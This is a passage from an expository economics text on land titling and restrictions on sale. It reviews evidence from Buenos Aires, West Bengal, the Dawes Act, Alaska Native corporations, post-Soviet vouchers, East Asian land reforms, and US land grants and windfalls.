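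By 2003, about 70 percent of houses on titled plots had good walls, compared with 50 percent on untitled plots. Titled houses also had 12 percent more floor space and scored 37 percent higher for overall appearance. Titled households were smaller, with 5.1 members compared with 6.1, mainly because fewer relatives lived with them. Among families who got title in 1989, children aged 18 to 20 were 27 percentage points more likely to have finished secondary school. That estimate is imprecise, and children in families who got title in 1998 showed no such gain.

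Titles did little to help families borrow. Only 4 percent of the families with 1989 titles had ever received a mortgage, although the economist Hernando de Soto had argued that poor people could use titled property as collateral and invest the loans. Argentine banks lent mainly to people with steady formal jobs, and evicting a poor family could cost more than the plot was worth. Titled households did not have higher incomes either.

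The law also barred the new owners from selling for ten years, which helps separate the effect of secure ownership from the effect of being able to sell or mortgage. Families who got title in 1998 still could not do either in 2003, but their houses were 19 percentage points more likely than untitled ones to have good walls. The difference was similar for families with 1989 titles, at 23 points. Security therefore seems to explain most of the building, though some families may have built with a later sale in mind.

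*The effects of land titling on the urban poor* (Cameron, Whitney and Winters, 2015) reproduced Galiani and Schargrodsky's main results, which held up under other methods. It could not check how the variables had been constructed, because the original questionnaires and raw data were unavailable. The natural experiment also depends on the decisions of only 13 owners or groups of owners.

Some of the titles later fell out of date. *The Deregularization of Land Titles* (Galiani and Schargrodsky, 2016) reports a 2010 survey of 368 plots whose occupants had been eligible for title 12 to 21 years earlier. On 106 of them, or 29 percent, the legal owner was no longer the person residents regarded as the real owner. Death was the most common reason. Ownership had changed after a death in 72 cases, and the family had completed the legal transfer in only 10 of those cases.

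One resident, Griselda, lived on a plot still registered to her dead mother-in-law. She had separated from her violent husband, but they could not afford the inheritance process or a divorce, so they could not legally divide the plot or the proceeds of selling it. He lived in a room at the back and still sometimes hit her. Galiani and Schargrodsky suggest that the legal fees were too high for families this poor and plots this cheap. A program that pays for the first title but not for later transfers may have to title the same plots again a generation later.

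### Secure tenants in West Bengal

A government can also make people more secure without making them owners. The Indian state of West Bengal did this for sharecroppers, tenants who pay their rent as a share of the crop. A 1955 law had promised them lasting rights, but landlords used loopholes and threats to stop them from registering. In 1977 voters elected a left-wing government that closed most of the loopholes and sent officials from village to village to register tenants. The campaign was called Operation Barga, after the local word for sharecropping.

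A registered tenant could stay on the land permanently and pass the tenancy to heirs. In return, the tenant had to give the landlord a quarter of the crop, keep the land in use and not sublet it. The tenant could not sell the tenancy. The share of sharecroppers who had registered rose from 15 percent to 65 percent by 1993.

Banerjee, Gertler and Ghatak (2002), in *Empowerment and Efficiency*, explain how this could affect harvests. In a simplified version of their model, a tenant who puts in effort e produces e units of crop, at a personal cost of ½ce², where a larger c means that effort is more costly. If the tenant keeps a share s of the crop, the best choice is the level of effort that maximizes

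s × e − ½ × c × e²

The solution is e = s ÷ c, so a tenant who keeps half the crop works half as hard as an owner would, and one who keeps three-quarters works three-quarters as hard. Raising the tenant's share from 50 to 75 percent would therefore increase output by half. Secure tenure also gives tenants a reason to make improvements that take years to pay off, such as manuring the soil. But it could also reduce effort, because the landlord can no longer threaten to evict tenants after a poor harvest.

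Banerjee and colleagues surveyed 480 sharecroppers about the reform. The proportion who kept more than half the crop rose from 17 to 39 percent. Eighty percent said landlords in their village had threatened evictions before the reform, and 96 percent said evicting a registered tenant had since become difficult or impossible. Only about 12 percent said they or their fathers had been threatened over low production, so removing that threat probably did little harm.

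Banerjee and colleagues estimated the reform's effect on harvests by comparing West Bengal with neighboring Bangladesh, which had similar farming but no such reform. Rice yields had grown at about the same rate in both places in the decade before Operation Barga. Between 1979 and 1993 they rose by 69 percent in West Bengal and 44 percent in Bangladesh. After adjusting for rainfall, irrigation and improved rice varieties, the estimated advantage for West Bengal in 1988–91 was 18 percent. Adjusting only for rainfall, it was 5 to 8 percent, because irrigation and improved varieties had spread faster in Bangladesh. The estimate therefore depends a good deal on how well the adjustments for those two factors work.

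They also compared districts within West Bengal as registration spread. The comparison suggested that the reform had raised average rice yields by 20 percent, which was 28 percent of the growth over the period. For sharecropped land alone they calculated a gain of 62 percent, but the 95 percent confidence interval was wide, from 15 to 105 percent.

The figure for sharecropped land is based on the assumption that the reform did not affect other farms, which may be wrong. Bardhan and Mookherjee (2007), in *Land Reform and Farm Productivity in West Bengal*, used data on individual farms and also found that productivity rose after more tenants in a village had registered. But the direct effect on tenants' farms was small compared with the spillovers to farms without tenants. The evidence that the campaign raised harvests is therefore stronger than the evidence that security made tenants much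 more productive.

### Why governments withhold title

Despite the benefits of secure ownership, governments often hand out land without it. In *Property without Rights*, the political scientist Michael Albertus (2021) argues that many do so on purpose. Over the past century, major land reforms have affected more than a billion people in over a third of the world's countries, but they have rarely given recipients complete rights. Authoritarian governments carried out most of these reforms, and Albertus thinks they withheld title to keep rural people dependent.

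A farmer without title cannot use the land as collateral for a bank loan, and so may depend on officials for loans, seed and fertilizer. If those officials can also take the land away, the farmer risks losing it by joining a protest or supporting the opposition. On this account, withholding title keeps the countryside loyal to the government but slows growth and increases inequality.

*Evidence on the Rise and Fall of Property Rights Gaps* (Albertus 2020) tested the theory on Latin America from 1920 to 2010. Recipients were most likely to lack full rights where authoritarian rulers were not allied with large landowners. *Property Rights Gaps around the World* (Albertus 2020) extended the work to all major redistributive land reforms between 1900 and 2010. Later governments sometimes completed the titles, usually after a country became democratic or came under foreign pressure. That timing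 supports the theory, because the fall of a dictator would not by itself end a shortage of surveyors.

The motive is still hard to establish, because a missing title looks the same whether an official withheld it or never got around to issuing it. *Property Rights Provide an Exit from Social Institutions* (Balán, 2026) notes that less than 10 percent of land in sub-Saharan Africa is formally registered, and that governments often lack both the capacity and the incentive to register it. A regime that gives away millions of acres in a few years may do so faster than its land office can issue titles. *The Political Origins of the Property Rights Gap* (Albertus, 2020) considers weak capacity and left-wing ideology as rival explanations, but a country that democratizes may be improving its bureaucracy at the same time.

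Elected governments give partial rights too. West Bengal's government left ownership with the landlords, and Banerjee and colleagues observe that limited reforms of this kind are easier to pass than full redistribution. The United States withheld full title from many Native Americans for decades. According to the reference publisher EBSCO, under a 1906 law recipients of reservation land did not become citizens until they had full ownership. Whether the people receiving land can vote may matter more than whether their country holds elections.

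### The Dawes Act and the loss of Native land

The Dawes Act of 1887 let the president divide Native American reservations into individual plots, or allotments. Heads of household received 160 acres and single adults 80. President Theodore Roosevelt later called the law "a mighty pulverizing engine to break up the tribal mass." White reformers supported it because they thought private farming would make Native Americans more like white settlers, while land speculators and western politicians wanted the land.

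The reformers worried that settlers would cheat the new owners, so the government kept each allotment in trust. According to the Indian Land Tenure Foundation's *Land Tenure History*, the family could use the land but could not sell it and needed federal approval to lease it. After 25 years the family would receive full ownership, which American law calls "fee simple".

From 1906, officials could grant full ownership sooner to anyone they judged "competent". Dippel and Frye (2019), in *The Effect of Land Allotment on Native American Households*, compare this to a conditional welfare payment, because families could earn title by showing they had assimilated. Churchgoing and "civilized dress" could help persuade an official.

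Families often began losing their land once they had full ownership. They owed property taxes, which those with little cash might be unable to pay, and they faced buyers, some of whom used intimidation or fraud. Native landholdings shrank from 138 million acres in 1887 to 48 million in 1934, according to the Indian Land Tenure Foundation and FEMA's *Allotment and Attempted Assimilation Period (1871-1928)*. EBSCO and the encyclopedia entry *Dawes General Allotment Act* give the 1934 figure as 52 million.

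Writers often cite this as proof that poor people should not be free to sell what they receive, but most of the land went another way. EBSCO reports that the government declared 60 million acres to be "excess" and disposed of them itself. Subtracting this from the total loss leaves

138 − 52 − 60 = 26 million acres

or 30 million if the lower figure for 1934 is right. Sales, fraud and tax seizures after allotment therefore account for at most about a third of the loss. That is still an area roughly the size of Ohio or larger, and a permanent ban on sales might have saved much of it. But a ban would have done nothing about the larger part, which the government took before any family had the chance to sell.

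### Land that nobody could sell

In 1934 Congress ended allotment. Land that families already owned outright stayed that way, but land still in trust remained there indefinitely, even if the family had expected full ownership after 25 years. Families could not easily sell or mortgage trust land, and it became harder to use with each generation of heirs.

When the owner of an ordinary American farm died, the heirs could usually sell it and split the money, or one could take out a mortgage and buy out the others. Heirs to trust land could do neither, so they all became co-owners of the undivided plot.

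Suppose each owner of a 160-acre allotment has four children, who inherit equal shares, and the land rents for $10 an acre. After g generations there are 4^g owners. Suppose also that any one owner has a 95 percent chance of agreeing to a given proposal, independently of the others. The chance that everyone agrees is then 0.95 multiplied by itself once for each owner. (All these figures are invented.)

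| Owners | Number | Each one's share, in acres | Yearly rent for each | Chance that all agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original family head | 1 | 160 | $1,600 | 95% |
| Children | 4 | 40 | $400 | 81% |
| Grandchildren | 16 | 10 | $100 | 44% |
| Great-grandchildren | 64 | 2.5 | $25 | 4% |

Each great-grandchild owns a sixty-fourth share of the whole plot, so none of them can fence off 2.5 acres. Anyone who wants to build a house or sell the land has to find 63 relatives and persuade nearly all of them. Physically dividing the plot would remove the need for agreement but leave 64 farms too small to support anyone.

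Real cases can be worse than the example. *Property Rights without Transfer Rights* (Dippel, Frye and Leonard, 2020) reports that the average allotment in trust has 13 claimants, and cites a 40-acre tract on the Lake Traverse reservation that had 439 owners in 1987. Two-thirds of those owners received less than a dollar a year in rent, and the largest shareholder received $82.85. According to an earlier draft, *The Costs of 'Tenancy in Common'* (Dippel, Frye and Leonard, 2019), heirs have to agree almost unanimously to sell the land or change its use.

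The government has spent years buying back these fragments. The Bureau of Indian Affairs reports that its first program acquired 427,313 shares and returned the equivalent of 642,555 acres to tribal ownership, or about an acre and a half per share. A larger program ran from 2012 to 2022, after heirs sued the government for mismanaging the income from their land.

### What the trust rules did to land use

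To estimate how much the restrictions reduced land use, Dippel and colleagues compared about 42,000 plots still in trust with 26,000 that had passed into full ownership. Satellite images showed how much of each plot had crops or buildings in 2012. Farmers were growing crops on 28 percent of the average fully owned plot and 11 percent of the average trust plot. Much of that gap arose because the fully owned plots were on better land. Between plots in the same two-mile square, where soil and terrain were about equal, the gap was 4.5 percentage points, which is still large given that only 11 percent of trust land had crops.

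Officials may also have given full ownership to the better farmers, whose descendants might have done well anyway. Dippel and colleagues address this by using the year the government issued each allotment. Young children received their plots later than adults did, so their plots were more likely to still be in trust when the 1934 law took effect. This timing did not depend on farming talent, though later recipients may have been given land that others had passed over. This method produced larger estimates than comparing neighbors did.

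The gap in farming was mostly in place by 1974, the first year with satellite data. The gap in buildings opened only after that, as jobs on reservations moved from farming into services, tourism and manufacturing, which need more construction and credit. A bank cannot seize a permanent house on trust land, but it can repossess a mobile home, and Native Americans have by far the highest rate of mobile-home ownership in the country.

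The University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Property rights, land use and economic development* (2023) summarizes later results from the same project, which are consistent with the earlier ones. Fully owned plots were 13 percent more likely to have buildings and had 35 percent more land under cultivation. The 2020 version estimated that full ownership adds between $973 and $4,765 to the value of an acre. This estimate is rough because it relies on the prices of land next to reservations.

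These studies measure what happened to the land, but the family that once owned it may have gained nothing. Suppose an allottee in 1915 sold a plot worth $4,000 for $1,500 to a settler whose grandchildren now grow wheat there. Satellite data would show productive land, even though the allottee's family lost $2,500 in the sale. The restrictions made trust land less useful but kept much of it in Native hands, and we can't determine how to weigh that harm against that benefit from estimates of land use.

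Ownership by the tribe as a whole is a possible solution. In most respects people used tribally owned land about as little as trust land, but after 1974 construction on it grew at the same rate as on fully owned land. A tribal government can approve a building without consulting hundreds of heirs. Dippel and colleagues conclude that trust land would be better either fully owned or returned to the tribe, and that each tribe should choose for itself.

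### Alaska Native corporations

The Alaska Native Claims Settlement Act of 1971 provided about 44 million acres and $962.5 million to settle the land claims of Alaska's Native peoples. Congress put most of this wealth into 12 regional corporations and some 200 village corporations, rather than creating individual plots or reservations. Every eligible Native person alive on the day the act passed could enroll, and each enrollee normally received 100 shares in a regional corporation. Most also received shares in a village corporation.

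Shareholders could not sell their shares for 20 years. They could leave them to heirs, or lose some in a divorce, but no outsider could buy a corporation and its land. The ban was due to end in 1991, and as that date approached, many people feared that poor shareholders would sell cheaply and Native people would lose control of the land. Congress amended the law in the late 1980s to keep the ban in place unless a corporation's shareholders voted to lift it, and the regional corporations have kept it.

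Shares in a corporation can pass through many generations without the trouble that afflicted allotments, where a great-grandchild with a sixty-fourth of the land can help to block a decision. If 100 shares pass to four children and then to 16 grandchildren, each grandchild has 6.25 shares, with a small vote and a smaller dividend. The directors can still lease land or sign a contract without asking all 16.

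The ban on sales also has drawbacks. A shareholder who needs money for a house or an operation cannot raise it by selling shares. There is no share price that would fall if a corporation were badly managed, and no investor can take over a failing one and replace its directors. Several regional corporations lost heavily in their first two decades, and one filed for bankruptcy in 1986. Others have since grown into some of Alaska's largest businesses. Because all of them began under the same ban, there is no comparison group for measuring how much it contributed to either outcome.

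People born after 1971 received no shares unless they inherited some or their corporation voted to issue more. Several corporations have done so, which reduces existing shareholders' portions. Anyone who wants to give each citizen permanent shares, as some supporters of universal basic capital do, will have to decide what newborns get and who pays for it.

### Vouchers in Russia and Czechoslovakia

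Russia let people sell their privatization vouchers as soon as they received them. From October 1992 the government issued more than 140 million vouchers, nearly one per citizen, each with a face value of 10,000 rubles. Holders could exchange them for shares in a state company, place them in an investment fund or sell them for cash. Prices rose about 25-fold that year, and many people had lost their savings. Vouchers sold for roughly $4 to $20 each, many of them to dealers on street corners.

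Selling a voucher could be reasonable. Suppose a voucher will be exchanged for shares that pay $5 a year. An investor who wants a 10 percent return would pay $50 for it. A family that cannot tell a sound company from a bankrupt one, doubts that managers will ever pay a dividend, and needs food this month may sensibly take $10. When millions of families are in the same position, the price falls further, and people with cash can buy vouchers cheaply. A ban on sales would have kept the vouchers in the families' hands, but dishonest managers could still have withheld dividends, and the families would still have needed food.

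People who kept their stake often had little control over it. Workers in many Russian companies together acquired a majority of the shares, but managers usually stayed in charge and could pressure workers over how to vote and whom to sell to. Many of the funds that collected vouchers from the public later collapsed.

Czechoslovakia tried to prevent early sales. In 1992 adults could buy a book of vouchers for 1,035 crowns, about a week's average wage, and use the points in it to bid for shares. They could not legally sell the points, but they could assign them to a fund. Interest was modest until funds began to advertise. The best known, Harvard Capital and Consulting, which had no connection to Harvard University, promised people ten times their money after a year and a day. About 8.5 million people took part and placed some 72 percent of their points with funds.

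Some fund managers then moved assets out of the companies they controlled and into their own firms, which Czechs called "tunneling". The small shareholders still owned their shares, but their title was weak because the law gave them little protection against the people who managed their property. A ban on selling shares does not stop owners from handing over control of them, which can be just as costly.

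### Delayed sale, leasing and caps

Several rules fall between a free right to sell and a permanent ban, and the evidence is better for some than for others.

Delaying the right to sell does not seem to remove the benefits of secure ownership. In Buenos Aires, families built better houses while the ten-year bar was still in force. There was no great rush to sell afterward either. By late 2010, people reported purchases on only 33 of the 368 plots in the follow-up survey, or 9 percent, although the bar had ended about a decade earlier for most early recipients and in 2008 for the rest. But these families lived on their plots and had fought to keep them, while Russians had no such use for a voucher. Nobody has compared similar families with and without the delay, so it is unclear whether the bar prevented any bad sales.

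Delays are also easy to evade and extend. Many settlers who commuted their claims in Minnesota appear to have agreed to sell before they had title. The Dawes Act promised full ownership after 25 years and the Alaska settlement promised saleable shares after 20, but Congress made both restrictions indefinite for people still waiting. That may have been wise in Alaska, but recipients could not rely on the original date in either case.

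The case for allowing people to lease is stronger, since Mexico's ejido certificates let families rent out their plots and move away with little loss of farming. West Bengal did the opposite and forbade registered tenants to sublet. *Does Sharecropping Affect Productivity and Long-Term Investment?*, a later study that drew on a listing of 96,000 households, estimates that the state's tenancy arrangements reduce efficiency by at least 25 percent. The ban on subletting accounts for only part of that loss, which also includes the effect of sharecropping's weak incentives. The study also warns that the early gains from the reform may not last.

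A lease gives a family income from land it cannot farm and lets the family return to it later. But a lease does not help much once ownership is split among many people. The 439 owners of the tract at Lake Traverse received rent, though most got less than a dollar.

Another option is to let people sell only within a group. ICT's *How US allotment policy devastated Native lands* describes tribal rules under which local groups could sell their rights to use land to other members but never to outsiders. In 1992, Mexico similarly let farmers trade land within their community before some of them obtained full title. The University of Wisconsin–Madison reports that Mexican farms became more efficient, and suggests gradual conversion as a possible model for trust land. The drawback is a lower price. If an outsider would pay $10,000 for a plot and the richest neighbor only $6,000, the seller loses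 $4,000 by having to sell within the community.

The evidence is weakest for caps on how much one owner may accumulate. Estimates for the Philippine ceiling suggest that a cap does less damage if people can trade freely beneath it, but they do not show that the cap did any good. Caps are harder to enforce on shares than on land, because an owner can hide shares by holding them through several companies. Czech rules limited each fund to 20 percent of any one company, but a single manager could run several funds.

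## Support beyond the grant, and how long gains lasted

Secure title does little for a family that cannot afford to work the land. The Homestead Act did not supply the team of horses or oxen, plow, wagon, seed, well and housing that a homesteader needed, or the food to last until the first harvest. It also did not teach settlers to farm dry prairie or provide a nearby railroad to carry the crop to buyers, both of which helped.

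Free land saved a settler $182, but starting a farm cost $600 to $1,600, by Mattheis and Raz's estimate. A laborer in 1860 who earned $1.11 a day, worked 300 days a year and saved a fifth of the pay would put aside about $67 a year. At that rate, it would take nine years to save $600 or 24 years to save $1,600. Free land shortened that wait by less than three years.

Many families started with less by building sod houses, sharing a neighbor's team, or working for wages between harvests. Borrowing was hard until they held title to their land and could mortgage it.

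For a family short of equipment, more land may be worth nothing. Suppose that each $10 of equipment lets a family farm one more acre, and that each farmed acre earns $5 a year. Then

acres farmed = the smaller of (acres owned) and (money for equipment ÷ $10)

A family with 160 acres but only $100 can farm just 10 acres, and earns $50 a year. A second free plot would not change that. A $400 loan would let the family farm another 40 acres and earn $200 more, of which it would keep $160 after paying 10 percent interest. But the family would owe the interest even in a drought. The Birkelos in North Dakota borrowed to buy their horses and plow, and eventually lost the farm.

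### Freed people in the South and in the Cherokee Nation

The Cherokee Nation, in what is now northeastern Oklahoma, permitted slavery and fought for the Confederacy. In the peace negotiations of 1866, the United States made the Nation grant citizenship to the people it had enslaved, which gave them the right to claim unused land. In *The Righteous and Reasonable Ambition to Become a Landholder*, Miller (2020) compares these Cherokee Freedmen with Black people in the former Confederate states, few of whom got free land.

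According to an earlier draft, Miller's *Free Land and Black Property Ownership* (2010), the Cherokee Freedmen also received help. They could claim as much land as they could use by fencing it. Federal officials helped them get tools and seed, and stopped others from driving them off.

Under the Southern Homestead Act, by contrast, freed people received little besides land. They had to apply in person, and Mississippi had no land office until August 1868. Maps were so poor that many applicants had to hire their own surveyors. Some received transport and a month's food. Black families had filed about 4,000 claims by October 1869, 3,000 of them in Florida. Officials there had promised rations to Black homesteaders who fenced at least 10 acres by April 1868. Miller attributes Florida's high number of claims to this promise, although the state also had the most public land of the five. In July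 1868, Congress closed the agency that supplied the rations, and many of the homesteads failed.

By 1880, 67.8 percent of Black men who headed households in the Cherokee Nation owned a farm, almost the same as the 70.4 percent of other men there. To get a figure for the rural South, Miller had to combine two samples. About 43.4 percent of Black household heads were farmers and 28.4 percent of Black farmers owned their land, so the ownership rate was

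0.434 × 0.284 = 12.3 percent

The rate for other men in the rural South was 52.1 percent. The racial gap was therefore about 40 percentage points in the South and less than three in the Cherokee Nation.

Cherokee Freedmen were also more likely than Black farmers in the South to plant fruit trees, which take years to pay off, according to the Hoover Institution's *Forty Acres and (No) Mule Reduced Racial Inequality* (2022), Miller's own summary of the research. Black adults in the Cherokee Nation were at first less likely to be able to read than those in the South, but by 1900 they were more likely to. Their children were more likely to go to school.

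Kinder treatment is unlikely to explain this. Freedmen told a Senate committee in 1885 that the Cherokee kept them from voting, treated them unfairly in jury trials and gave them poor schools or none. But the two places differed in other ways, including how much good land was still unclaimed. The comparison also measures the combined effect of land, tools and protection, and the failures in the South suggest that land alone would have achieved much less.

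### Land reform in Japan, South Korea and Taiwan

The best-known successes of land reform that gave people support as well as land came in East Asia after the Second World War. Tenants in Japan, South Korea and Taiwan commonly gave landlords around half of their main crop as rent. Within about a decade, their governments had made most of them owners of the fields they already worked.

Japan acted first, under American occupation. A 1946 law made absentee landlords sell all their farmland to the government. Resident landlords could keep about one hectare of rented land, and a household's total holding could not normally exceed three hectares, with higher limits in Hokkaido. The government paid in bonds at prices it had fixed in 1945, and inflation soon made the payments almost worthless. The share of farmland under tenancy fell from 46 percent to about 10 percent by 1950.

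South Korea also set a ceiling of three hectares. Under its 1950 law, landlords received bonds worth one and a half years' harvest, and the new owners paid the same amount over five years, at 30 percent of a harvest each year. Wartime inflation destroyed much of the bonds' value. Many landlords had already sold land to their tenants because they expected the law.

Taiwan moved in three stages. In 1949 it capped rents at 37.5 percent of the main crop. It began selling public land, much of it formerly Japanese-owned, to farmers in 1951, and in 1953 it bought private rented land above about three hectares of average paddy. The price was two and a half years' harvest, and tenants could pay it over ten years at 4 percent interest. In equal payments, that comes to

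2.5 × 0.04 ÷ (1 − 1.04⁻¹⁰) = 0.31

or 31 percent of a harvest each year. The new owners therefore paid less than the capped rent while they were buying, and after ten years they owed nothing more for the land.

Taiwan's landlords received 70 percent of their compensation in bonds payable in rice or sweet potatoes, which protected them from inflation. The other 30 percent came as shares in four state companies. Many small landlords knew little about shares and sold them cheaply, as Russians later did with their vouchers.

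The new owners had an advantage over most homesteaders because they already had houses, tools and experience farming that land. But some had depended on their landlords for loans or help selling their crops, and someone had to replace those services. In Taiwan, farmers' associations offered credit, storage and advice, and an American-funded commission paid for irrigation, research and training. Japan set up a national network of farm cooperatives in 1947 and an advisory service a year later.

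While supporting farmers, Taiwan's government also controlled the supply of fertilizer and made them trade rice for it on poor terms, which amounted to a heavy tax. South Korea offered much less help at first because war broke out just as its reform began. It built most of its cooperative network after 1961, so its reform is weak evidence for the value of early support.

In *How Asia Works* (2013), Joe Studwell described these reforms as the first step in the region's growth. He argued that small farmers with secure land and good support raised their yields, which provided food, savings and customers for new industries. More recent research suggests that the reforms played a smaller role. The economists Oliver Kim and Jen-Kuan Wang compared parts of Taiwan where the government had redistributed more and less land, and found that selling public land raised rice yields modestly but breaking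 up private estates did not. The legal scholar Mark Ramseyer found that farm productivity in Japan later grew most slowly in the areas where the most land had changed hands. Those areas may have differed in other ways, but if redistribution had driven growth, one would expect the opposite pattern.

The rent rules may explain why buying out Taiwan's landlords raised yields so little. Officials set the 37.5 percent rent as a share of a standard harvest, which they fixed in 1949. A tenant who grew more than that kept all the extra, just as an owner would, so becoming an owner made the family richer but gave it little more reason to work harder.

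The reforms' effect on growth is also hard to separate from other causes. All three countries received large amounts of American aid, and Taiwan already had irrigation and improved rice varieties from Japanese rule. Still, a tenant family that stopped giving half its rice to a landlord was much better off even if its yields never rose. The evidence for that benefit is far stronger than the evidence that land reform caused the region's industrial growth.

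### Homesteaders and cash buyers in Colorado

American homesteaders are harder to trace than East Asian tenants because many moved to their land from far away. Smith and colleagues have matched 78,000 of Colorado's 218,000 land patents to census records, which show the owners' occupations before and after they claimed land. They measured each person's progress with an occupational score based on the typical 1950 income for that person's occupation.

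In 1880, the people who would homestead in the 1890s had about the same scores as those who would buy land for cash. By 1900, the homesteaders were more than three points behind, or about 30 percent of a standard deviation. The gap later narrowed but did not close. Among people Smith and colleagues could follow over time, homesteaders' scores rose by two points and cash buyers' by four.

The occupational score is a poor measure of what a homesteader gained. It gives every farmer the same value regardless of farm size, and farming ranked low in 1950. A clerk who came to own 160 good acres could therefore appear to have moved down. Homesteaders had to farm their land, while someone who paid cash could keep a store in town, so part of the gap may reflect that requirement.

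The results are also preliminary and cover only Colorado. Smith and colleagues are still working on comparisons with people who failed to get title, never tried, or never moved west. Until those are ready, the figures cannot show whether a homestead made a poor family better or worse off. They also do not show whether the children gained, which is what most research on windfalls examines.

### Georgia's 1832 land lottery

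Georgia ran a lottery in 1832 for land it was taking from the Cherokee, most of whom the government expelled in 1838. Almost every eligible white man entered, and about one draw in five won a plot of 160 acres. Winners paid $18 to register the plot and could sell it immediately without seeing it. Because the losers were otherwise much like the winners, comparing the two groups shows what the land did for the winners.

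Bleakley and Ferrie (2016), in *Shocking Behavior*, searched the 1850 census for men who must have lived in Georgia just before the lottery, judging by where their children were born. They found 14,306 and matched 1,758 of them to a name on the published list of winners. Eighteen years after the draw, the winners were on average $748 richer than the others. An unskilled laborer working 200 days a year would have needed about five years to earn that much.

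The money did not help the winners' descendants in any way that Bleakley and Ferrie could detect. Winners had slightly more children but were no more likely to send them to school. As adults, their sons were no richer and no more likely to be literate, and the winners' grandchildren had no advantage in school attendance or literacy. If the winners had divided their extra wealth among their children, each son should have been about $140 richer in 1870. Under reasonable assumptions, the data rule out a gain that large. Some of the name matches are probably wrong, which would make any effect look smaller, but Bleakley and Ferrie could still detect the fathers' gain using the same matches.

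*Up from Poverty* (2012), a related paper by Bleakley and Ferrie, found that the poorest third of winners were about as poor in 1850 as the poorest third of losers. Most of the gain appeared in the upper half of the wealth distribution.

This is a problem for the idea of a poverty trap. Suppose it takes at least $400 to start a farm that can support a family, and a laborer can never save more than $50 before an illness or a bad winter uses it up. The laborer will stay poor, while someone who begins with $400 can prosper. A single gift of $700 should free the laborer for good, so the lottery should have reduced the number of very poor men, but it did not. Bleakley and Ferrie suggest that some winners lacked the skill to run a farm, spent the money quickly or took reckless risks, but they did not determine which of these mattered most.

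The case against a poverty trap is weaker than it looks because the 1850 wealth figures covered only land and slaves. A winner who had paid off debts, or fed his family better for ten years, would look as poor in those figures as a man who had won nothing. Because the study compared whole groups, it also cannot show which winners would have been poor without the prize.

### Oil under Oklahoma farms

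Oil gave some Oklahoma homesteaders a much larger windfall. They had settled before anyone knew where the oil was, and a company that found it usually paid the landowner one-eighth of the proceeds. *The Long-Run Effects of Parental Wealth Shocks on Children* (Ellsworth, Fillmore and colleagues, 2025) compared homesteaders who had oil with neighbors who did not.

Ellsworth and colleagues compared families with and without oil in the same township, a square six miles on each side, so that both groups had access to the same schools and lived through the same local boom. Because the records do not show which wells were dry, they counted a family as having oil only if its plot had at least four wells, and compared these families with those that had no wells. The median windfall was about $14,000, or 28 years' earnings for a manual laborer.

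By 1930, homesteaders with oil were 11.6 percentage points less likely to be working or looking for work, and 13.3 points more likely to live in a town or city. Their children who were under 18 when oil was discovered nearby got 1.1 more years of schooling. Oil raised the share who had finished high school by about 17 points, from 46 percent in the comparison group. Sons worked in occupations where typical incomes were 14 percent higher. Daughters were less likely to have married by 1940, probably because they were marrying later.

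Ellsworth and colleagues found no effect on home ownership. Their estimates of effects on earnings and home values were large but very uncertain, because they had usable data for few people. The study includes only 201 children whose families had oil. Its main result has also changed. The January 2024 draft, *The Long Run Effects of Parental Wealth Shocks on Children* (2024), reported that wealth did not appear to affect education. People who were already 26 to 29 when oil was discovered gained little schooling, which supports the later result because one would expect this if the money itself made the difference.

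*Black Gold* (Villarreal, 2025) studied similar luck among the Creek Freedmen, people once enslaved by members of the Creek Nation, and their descendants. When the government broke up the Creek reservation around 1900, every man, woman and child on the rolls received 160 acres. Of the 6,836 Freedmen who received land, 293 had a producing oil well on it by 1918. One of them, Sarah Rector, was 11 years old when drillers struck oil on her plot in 1913, and she was soon reported to be earning $300 a day. Most received far less. Villarreal estimates that people with oil leases earned an average of $257 from them in 1909, when a typical farm family earned about $400.

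Between 1920 and 1940, teenagers in households with oil were 7.6 percentage points less likely to work and 6.3 points more likely to be in school. Landholders with oil had more than twice the odds of holding a white-collar rather than a blue-collar job. They were no more likely to own their homes in 1920, but 9.5 points more likely by 1940. The 1940 homeownership estimate is only marginally significant, and the estimated gains in high school and college completion are too imprecise to distinguish from chance.

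Congress had removed the limits on selling this land by 1908, so some of the Freedmen may have lost their plots before oil was produced. Villarreal counts them as having oil anyway, which would make the benefits look smaller than they were for those who received the money. Everyone in the study owned land at the start, so it measures the value of cash on top of a land grant, not the value of the grant itself.

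### The sons of Black landowners

Most Black families in the South received no free land, and the few who owned land had usually bought it. In *Black Americans' Landholdings and Economic Mobility after Emancipation*, Collins, Holtkamp and Wanamaker (2024) linked fathers in the 1880 census to their sons in 1900. Sons of Black landowning farmers were 7 percentage points more likely to own a home than sons of Black laborers, and 11 points more likely to be able to read.

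These differences do not show what a land grant would have done. A father who managed to buy a farm in the 1870s probably had more skill, money or education than his neighbors, and could have passed on those advantages without the land. Collins and colleagues point out that the effect of land may be smaller than the differences suggest. The differences were nearly as large between families in the same area, so better local opportunities explain little of them.

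The advantages were also small compared with the gap between Black and white families. About 75 percent of sons of the Black farmers with the most valuable land could read, roughly 20 points below the rate for sons of white farmers who owned no land. Land ownership did little to get Black sons into better-paid occupations. In *The Geography of Opportunity after the Civil War*, Collins and Holtkamp report that Black men who lived in cotton counties in 1870 were far less likely to own property in 1900 than those elsewhere, while location made little or no difference for white men.

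### Why some families gained more than others

| Study | Who gained | What they had that others did not | Results for the young |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bleakley and Ferrie | White men in Georgia, 1832 | Land worth about five years' wages | No gain in schooling, wealth or literacy |
| Ellsworth and colleagues | Oklahoma homesteaders | Oil royalties, with a median of 28 years' wages | 1.1 more years of schooling |
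| Villarreal | Creek Freedmen | Oil royalties of widely varying size | More teenagers in school and fewer at work |
| Miller | Cherokee Freedmen | Land, tools, seed and protection | Higher school attendance and literacy |
| Collins and colleagues | Black landowning farmers | Land, mostly bought | Higher literacy and home ownership, but not clearly because of the land |

An obvious difference between Georgia and Oklahoma is the size of the gift. A family with five years' wages still has to work, while one with 28 years' wages can retire. But Creek Freedmen also kept more of their teenagers in school, even though many Freedmen received modest royalties.

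The kind of gift may matter as much. A farmer who wins land can use more help working it, and a son or daughter is often the cheapest help. Families receive oil royalties whether or not anyone works, so parents can let their children stay in school. Ellsworth and colleagues think this may explain part of the difference. The families they studied also moved to towns, where high schools were easier to reach.

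Timing also mattered, because a windfall can buy more education when there is a school nearby and employers want its graduates. Georgia had no statewide system of public schools in the 1830s, so a father who wanted to educate his children had to find a school and usually pay for it. Oklahoma's oil families became rich while high schools were opening across the country.

Starting out poor does not seem to have prevented people from using a gift well. The Cherokee Freedmen had been enslaved a year or so before they could claim land, yet they did much better than the poorest winners in Georgia. The Freedmen had help with tools and seed and had to use the land to keep it, while the Georgia winners had no such support and could sell at once. The two groups also differed in almost everything else, so this comparison can't show whether the support made the difference.

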